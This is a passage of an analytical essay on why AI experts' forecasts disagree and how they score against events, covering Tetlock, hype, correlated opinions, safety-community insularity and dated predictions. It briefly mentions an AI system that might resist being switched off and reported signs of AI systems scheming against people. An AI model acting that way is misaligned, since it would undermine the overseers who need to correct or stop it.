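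Tetlock's findings give some reason to discount fame in AI, but they have limits. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock left out questions experts would find too easy, so the study understates what experts know. This matters less for AGI dates, which nobody finds easy to predict. A more serious problem is that assuming more of the same did well in Tetlock's tournaments, whereas in AI it has often meant underestimating progress. A hedgehog whose one idea was that networks would keep improving as they got bigger would have forecast AI progress better than many foxes.

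In another reply in Cato Unbound, the economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs on questions about what a policy would cause. He points out that in 1968 Milton Friedman correctly predicted, from a few simple principles, that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Much of the AI dispute is also about causes, such as whether a capable system would resist being switched off. A person with one well-chosen principle could be right about that and still be very bad at predicting when things will happen.

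Tetlock also classified his experts with a questionnaire, but nobody seems to have given it to the famous names in AI. Kurzweil's exponential curves, Yudkowsky's warnings and Marcus's case against deep learning each look like one big idea from outside, but so might the thesis that AI is a normal technology. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether the best-known AI experts forecast worse than obscure ones. Until someone does, the safest use of Tetlock's work is to give fame no weight as evidence of accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock make a similar point about credentials. In political and economic forecasting, they found that even Nobel laureates predicted little better than attentive newspaper readers.

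### Promises and the money behind them

A confident claim can also change the future it describes. Sociologists who study expectations in technology treat a promise as a cause of later events, because people act on it. If a company says that AGI is five years away, investors might provide money, graduates might apply for jobs, and universities might open new courses. The extra money and staff would help the company make faster progress, which would make the promise more likely to come true.

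People who act on the promise also become committed to it. Once the company has borrowed billions for data centres, it needs rapid growth to repay the debt, so it can't easily announce that AGI is 20 years away. Its competitors may privately think the predicted date is absurd but hire and build as if it were right, because they fear falling behind.

Computer chips are the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The industry came to use his observation as a baseline for its official plans, and every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore himself called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

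Expectations can't make a fundamentally flawed method work. In the 1980s, companies and governments invested in "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by specialists. The most ambitious project, Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade without producing anything like general intelligence. Forecasts can also undermine themselves. If a convincing warning leads to precautions that prevent the disaster, the person who gave it will look like an alarmist.

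Many people treat spending on AI as a forecast in its own right, but it doesn't independently confirm the forecasts that companies make. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure by early 2026, about 600 times what Cyc received in its whole decade. Companies that risk this much presumably expect something large. But Sarma and colleagues warn that the biggest spenders are often the companies that make the boldest forecasts. Those forecasts help to raise the money, and enthusiasts then cite the spending as evidence for the forecasts.

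Large investments are also weaker evidence of belief than their size suggests. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion for a chance at a business worth $1 trillion. The investment breaks even if the chance of success is 10 per cent. If a rival's success would also destroy the company's existing business, worth another $1 trillion, a 5 per cent chance is enough. So its directors could approve the spending even if they thought the technology would probably disappoint. Sarma and colleagues add that the giants have few other attractive places to put so much money. They still rate investment as a fairly robust signal, which is reasonable if they mean a signal of what the industry believes, though the industry could be wrong.

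### Critics who believe the advertisement

Critics can spread a company's promises too. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, tells investors that its advertising is extremely effective at making people buy things, and Doctorow compares this to selling them a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the claim that Zuckerberg makes to investors.

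Critics who believe a company's advertising can object to the wrong harm. For example, a firm might sell software to judge job applicants' honesty from their faces. A critic who believes the advertisement will object that the software invades applicants' privacy by exposing their character. But if the software can't detect honesty at all, it harms applicants by rejecting them at random, and the remedy is to test it.

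Vinsel's complaint is often used against people who fear extinction, as in Vice's *Big Tech wants you to think AI will kill us all*, but he also directs it at academic critics. According to a commentary published by the National Education Policy Center, he argues that they often choose their topics from the latest product announcements, such as those for self-driving cars, without checking how common the technology or its harms are. Someone who predicts that chatbots will soon abolish most office jobs, and condemns them for it, has also accepted a seller's forecast without checking it.

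Those who warn of extinction can reply that their fear is older than the AI industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance came nearer as machines worked at a "higher and higher psychological level". Wiener was not selling AI products, unlike the companies that later took up the warning.

A company's claims about its product can be good publicity and still be true, as OpenAI's announcements about mathematics in 2026 were. People who hear the word "criti-hype" are tempted to assume that such claims must be false. To tell criti-hype from sound criticism, a reader can ask what evidence the critic has apart from the company's word.

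### Who is closest to the technology?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found another source of confidence when he studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built the systems knew how uncertain the tests were, and people far from the work or committed to rival weapons also had doubts. The most confident people were in between, such as officials and officers who relied on the missiles but had not made the measurements themselves. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, this middle group forms a dip that MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

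In AI, the groups might be engineers who watch training runs fail, investors and consultants who see only the finished model, and members of the public who don't trust any of them. A consultant can present a product's test score without having seen the badly worded questions behind it. She could be certain of the score without being dishonest, because she never heard the doubts about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports a version of this idea, because the researchers closest to the technology had more varied and uncertain views than the public debate suggests. This support is weak, since varied answers show that researchers disagree with each other, and each of them could still be certain. The survey also didn't include investors, officials or consultants for comparison, so it couldn't show that people in the middle are more certain.

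Its comparison between workplaces gives mixed support for MacKenzie's idea. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4 per cent), as the idea would predict if they had seen products fall short of their promises. But they were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks.

In AI it isn't even clear who is closest. A professor of computer vision works on AI every day but may never have seen an unreleased language model. An engineer at Anthropic has seen one but may know little about how a hospital would use it. Each could place the other in the trough. Many people who build the most advanced models also seem quite sure of themselves, which doesn't fit MacKenzie's pattern. Either they are an exception, or what they have seen of the technology justifies their confidence.

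### Ten voices and two sources

People who can't check a claim often count the experts who support it, and this works well if the experts reached their views separately. Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears ten experts predict it. She thinks each expert is twice as likely to make this prediction if it is right as if it is wrong. If the experts reached their views separately, she should double her odds ten times.

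But suppose five of the ten got their date from a former laboratory researcher, the other five got theirs from a well-known forecasting model, and none added any evidence. The listener has heard from two sources, so she should double the odds only twice. If the researcher had based his date on the model, there would be only one source.

| What lies behind the ten predictions | Odds multiplied by | Listener's estimate |
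|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| Two independent sources | 4 | 50% |
| One source | 2 | 33% |

Most experts neither copy completely nor work alone. If *n* equally accurate forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *r*, then averaging their forecasts removes as much random error as averaging *N* independent ones, where

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the example, 20 of the 45 possible pairs of experts share a source, so *r* is 20/45 and *N* is 2. Even with a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasters are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 3.3. Once opinions are linked, adding more people with the same links adds almost no information.

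AGI forecasting has some of these links. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, one of the most influential, estimates when computing power will match what the human brain is thought to need, and gave a median date of about 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended this kind of model to the speed of takeoff. Both worked for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Sarma and colleagues note that no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model, and that forecasters and laboratories share social networks, which can make their errors similar. The same caution applies to the RAND study's own finding that several independent methods now give earlier dates, because the people who use those methods read each other's work.

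Deferring to a better-informed colleague is often sensible, but people who report a borrowed estimate as their own can make one opinion look like several. Suppose Ana tells Ben that AGI is ten years away, Ben repeats it to a journalist, and Ana then reads that experts expect AGI within ten years. She becomes more confident, although the article only repeats her own estimate. Forecasters could avoid this by giving two figures, one from before they heard other people's views and one from after.

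Fisher and Severini observe that policy leaders often defer to an AI expert community of overlapping groups of computer scientists, company leaders and think-tank researchers. Because the groups overlap, an official who consults one member of each may mistake their views for three independent opinions.

### Three close communities

Researchers have studied the AI safety community the most. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain one another. For example, a student might read about extinction in a university club, take advice from a sympathetic careers organisation, join an AI company, and then talk on a forum with people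 who followed the same path.

Shared funding and personal relationships make the AI safety community more close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that since January 2024 Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving and a few like-minded donors also support much of the training for new researchers. Staff move between the funders, the companies and the non-profits that test the companies' models, and many of them live with or date each other. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from this criticism.

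The range of opinion in a close community can narrow without anyone enforcing it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recently hiring, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take on someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. Young researchers can also see which subjects attract grants. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the popularity of research into the inner workings of networks on the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that a small, overlapping set of authors may be reading too much into signs that AI systems scheme against people, much as researchers 50 years ago did with apes' use of sign language.

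Safety researchers can fairly reply that they built their own institutions partly because universities ignored them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until recently most academics dismissed them as "very fringe". Peer review also takes months in a field where models change in weeks, and some overworked reviewers now give the work to ChatGPT. The community has also paid people to disagree with it, as Open Philanthropy did in the 2023 project with sceptics. These points explain why the circle is small, and the last is real evidence of openness, but agreement inside the circle still deserves less weight than the same agreement among strangers.

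AI companies narrow opinion more formally. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about appearances. He said some people avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. A former OpenAI researcher said in the same article that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, the published research will look more hopeful than the researchers are.

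Company staff can answer that they agree because they have seen the same models, and that outsiders are guessing. Fisher and Severini recount that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress that public discussion treats AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Her testimony is useful evidence of their sincerity because she had left the company. But people who have seen the same models can still copy each other's views about what the next one will do.

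Academic critics of the industry also form a close community. They tend to co-author papers within their own field, and they review each other's work and compete for grants from the same few public bodies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the outrage among AI ethics researchers at the 2023 letters calling for a pause. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called a related statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference". A young ethics researcher who took extinction seriously might have hesitated to say so. Yet the fear extended beyond the people who wrote the letters. In a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which *Measuring the Machine* also cites, 36 per cent thought a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war was plausible.

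The critics reply that they study documented harms, publish in journals that outsiders can scrutinise, and mostly don't depend on companies or on donors who fear extinction. Those are real advantages. Peer review catches errors that a friendly forum may miss, though it is less likely to catch an assumption that author and reviewer share.

None of this shows which community is the most closed. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only AI safety, so their work can't show whether its members copy each other more than company engineers or ethics professors do. A fair comparison would ask people in all three groups where they first came across their main beliefs about AI, and then count how many separate sources they name rather than how many people share a belief.

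## Whose confident claims have held up?

Nobody can settle who is right by counting experts, but some of their forecasts can now be checked. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, programming and written tests. Well-known promises that machines would soon replace drivers, radiologists or programmers have mostly not come true on time. Optimists, sceptics and people who warn of catastrophe have all made bad predictions, and the most important forecasts, about AGI and extinction, cannot be checked yet.

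### How to score a forecast

The Brier score for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and lower scores are better. A forecast of 2 per cent for something that then happens scores (1 − 0.02)², or 0.96.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
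| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A bad score on one event doesn't make someone a bad forecaster. The cautious expert who gave all 100 upheavals a 10 per cent chance averaged 0.09, despite scoring 0.81 on each of the ten that happened.

Most famous claims about AI can't be scored this way because the speaker gave no probability or no deadline. Someone who says flatly that a thing will happen by a certain year has in effect given it a probability of 100 per cent, and scores 1 if it doesn't happen. A claim that something "could" happen soon can't be proved wrong.

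### Famous claims and their deadlines

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be "the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Came 30 years late |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" people can do | 1985 | Still not true |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | "No chess program can play even amateur chess" | None | A program beat him in 1967 |
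| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | It is "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning will outdo radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Hospitals still need radiologists |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | It had none |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | None | ChatGPT appeared eight months later |
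| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | "Close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem | Mid-2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for programming as a whole |

Simon helped to found AI research and later won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, so ignorance can't explain his mistakes. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a mathematician compared OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof to that match.

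Dreyfus, a philosopher, ridiculed Simon's dates in a paper for RAND, and he was right about them. He also argued that good players rely on a feel for the board that a program could not match by counting through moves. He was wrong about what that method could achieve, since Deep Blue won largely by using it, at about 200 million positions a second. The sentence in the table described the programs of 1965 and was not a forecast, so Dreyfus's defeat in 1967 did not disprove it, although people often cite that defeat as proof that sceptics are always wrong.

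Hinton also advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. In 2025 American programmes offered a record number of training places, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hinton had allowed that AI might take ten years to read scans better than radiologists, and those ten years ended in November 2026. Whether it now does depends on the scan and the test, and he had specified neither. His advice was wrong in any case, because radiologists do much more than read images. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Until about 2023 he also thought that AI smarter than people was decades away, so he has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress.

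Marcus can fairly reply that the faults he described in 2022, such as made-up claims stated confidently, have not gone away. He also recommended combining neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules, and OpenAI's mathematicians do use a rule-based program to check proofs. But he never said what would count as hitting the wall, so his supporters can keep redefining it. LeCun was more specific, saying in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, chatbots could correctly answer a question about what happens to the object, though LeCun would say that a correct answer doesn't show understanding.

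Amodei's claim about code was less absurd than it looked at the deadline. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous blog, records that he first defended the claim as true within Anthropic and then narrowed it to many of its teams. By June 2026, nine months after the deadline, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, so the claim was roughly true of his own company, but he was wrong about everyone else.

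### Tests that AI passed too soon

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people remember the predictions that turned out spectacularly right or wrong. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is more useful, because its participants had to answer the same questions whether or not they felt sure. By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI achievements that later happened.

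| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad, those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. People known for their worries about AI did only a little better. In 2022 Paul Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Their scores are 0.85 and at most 0.71.

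The tournament's forecasters expected too little of AI but too much of two other technologies, so something about AI in particular misled them. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

The LEAP panel has made the same mistake with newer tests. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved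 three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a smaller advance than the percentages suggest. That is a good reason not to read much into the size of the jump, but the panel had forecast the best single model's score, and its forecast was far too low.

In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, here the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The best model's horizon was then an hour and a half. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast, and more than seven months of the year remained. The final figure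 cannot be lower than this, because the forecasts are for the longest horizon reached by the end of the year.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Up to 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours and proved that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) put it. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI.

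A year earlier, the LEAP panel had estimated the chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the spread of the experts' answers, and the last column scores those answers against the outcome, which was that AI did it.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027, median expert | 10% | 0.81 |
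| By 2030, median expert | 20% | 0.64 |
| By 2040, median expert | 60% | 0.16 |
| By 2040, lowest quarter of experts | 30% or less | 0.49 or more |
| By 2040, highest quarter of experts | 81% or more | 0.04 or less |

An expert who said 30 per cent was not necessarily unreasonable, since things with a 30 per cent chance happen often. The experts' timing is harder to excuse, because they had 15 years in mind and the first proof came within 13 months of the survey's opening.

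Their written reasons are more revealing than the scores. Many experts with low forecasts argued that the problems needed "truly out of the box thinking" that language models could not do, or pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, as saying in June 2025 that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Experts with high forecasts often relied on Hassabis, who had said that Google DeepMind was within "a year or year and a half" of a solution. His claim failed as a promise about his own company, but as a forecast about AI it was off by about two months.

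Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, called Hassabis's statement the biggest single influence on his estimate in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, even though Hassabis is a chief executive with an obvious interest in the answer. Mayland gave a 40 per cent chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80 per cent by 2040. He would have done worse if he had dismissed the claim because of who made it.

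Mayland gave only 2 per cent for 2027, a forecast that could score 0.96 or 0.0004. The panel's question depends on a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require at least two years to pass after publication before it awards a prize. Mayland had read the rules and concluded that almost nothing could satisfy them by the end of 2027. He may be right. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried", and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defended that slowness in December. If no confirmation comes in time, people who were wrong about AI will still get an excellent score for 2027.

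A dispute over credit should make less difference. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about his work with Alpöge on closely related problems, while OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its release. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI, so AI gave substantial help on either account. Stricter questions remain undecided. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to find a solution independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

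### Too slow on ability, too fast on the economy?

These cases suggest that people underestimate the technology and overestimate its economic effects, though the second claim is much less certain than the first.

In May 2025 Amodei warned of American unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put the rate at 4.0 per cent in November 2026. The first year passed without the rise, but his range runs to May 2030. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before, with growth at the low end of its range over the past two years. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

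National averages can hide damage to particular groups. Karger and colleagues cite research that found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish researchers found a similar fall but could not link it to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Economists who predicted small effects can't yet claim to have been right either. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Productivity growth ordinarily varies by far more than that, so growth of 2.1 per cent fits both his estimate and one five times as high. His forecast covers ten years, and fewer than three have passed.

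Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been both too high and too low. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* puts the most generous estimate for March 2026 at about $60 billion. But revenue has exceeded the forecasts in *AI 2027*, according to one of that scenario's graders in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

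The apparent pattern also mixes up what was forecast with who forecast it. Panels of experts made most of the forecasts that were too slow about ability, while inventors and company heads made most of those that were too fast about replacing workers. If Musk had forecast test scores and the LEAP panel had forecast robotaxis in 2019, the pattern might have been reversed. Simon's predictions were about ability, and they were decades too early. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, which is that since about 2022 forecasters have underestimated progress on tasks that a computer can mark, and the boldest claims about roads, hospitals and offices have come true late or not at all.

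### Claims that are still open

The AI Futures Project has checked *AI 2027* against events more carefully than most forecasters check their own work, and its results have changed considerably. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up AI gives to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. The second result depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and its view that AI causes about 80 per cent of the speed-up is a guess. The scenario predicts a superhuman programmer in March 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast a success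 or a failure.

Several other claims have dates that will allow a verdict:

| Who | Claim | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla robotaxis will be "widespread" | End of 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Gary Marcus | AI won't manage eight of ten listed feats, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | End of 2027 |
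| LEAP's median expert | Driverless cars will provide 7.3 per cent of American ride-hailing trips | 2027 |
| Persuasion tournament | Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists (superforecasters 1%, experts 9%) | 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent | May 2030 |

Some of these predictions will be much easier to judge than others. Musk gave no number for "widespread", so he and his critics may both claim to have won. Marcus has bet money against the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and they have agreed to let judges decide. The driverless-car forecast will test Mayland as well as the experts. He assumed that the cars' share of trips, 0.27 per cent at the end of 2024, would double every year, which gives 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. The experts expected a much faster start but nearly the same share by 2030.

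### Did expertise, fame or a stake help?

In the persuasion tournament, domain experts forecast the four AI results better than superforecasters did. The experts gave the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. Over all the resolved questions, including climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group was less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups would have.

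Short-term accuracy was also unrelated to people's views on extinction, so sceptics can't cite the superforecasters' general record to show that AI is safe, nor can those who warn of catastrophe cite AI's surprising test scores to prove they are right.

Company leaders have both fame and a stake in AI, but their recent forecasts have held up better than their critics expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his estimate, someone who heard a leader promise something in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and has argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, so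 he has a position to defend, although he says his own forecasts were too slow.

His result doesn't show that a stake makes people accurate. Leaders also see unreleased models, and that access may have improved their forecasts more than their interests distorted them. Eighteen months of fast progress is closer to one test than to dozens, because everyone who leaned towards early dates scored well, whatever their reasons. Simon also leaned towards early dates, and he would have scored terribly for 30 years.

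A fair comparison needs each person's complete record, and hardly anyone publishes one. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is an exception. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Quoting only the hits or only the misses would misrepresent that record. Leaving out early forecasts would also mislead. If Musk's robotaxis do become widespread, the forecast that comes true will be one of many he has made, the first of which was due in 2020.
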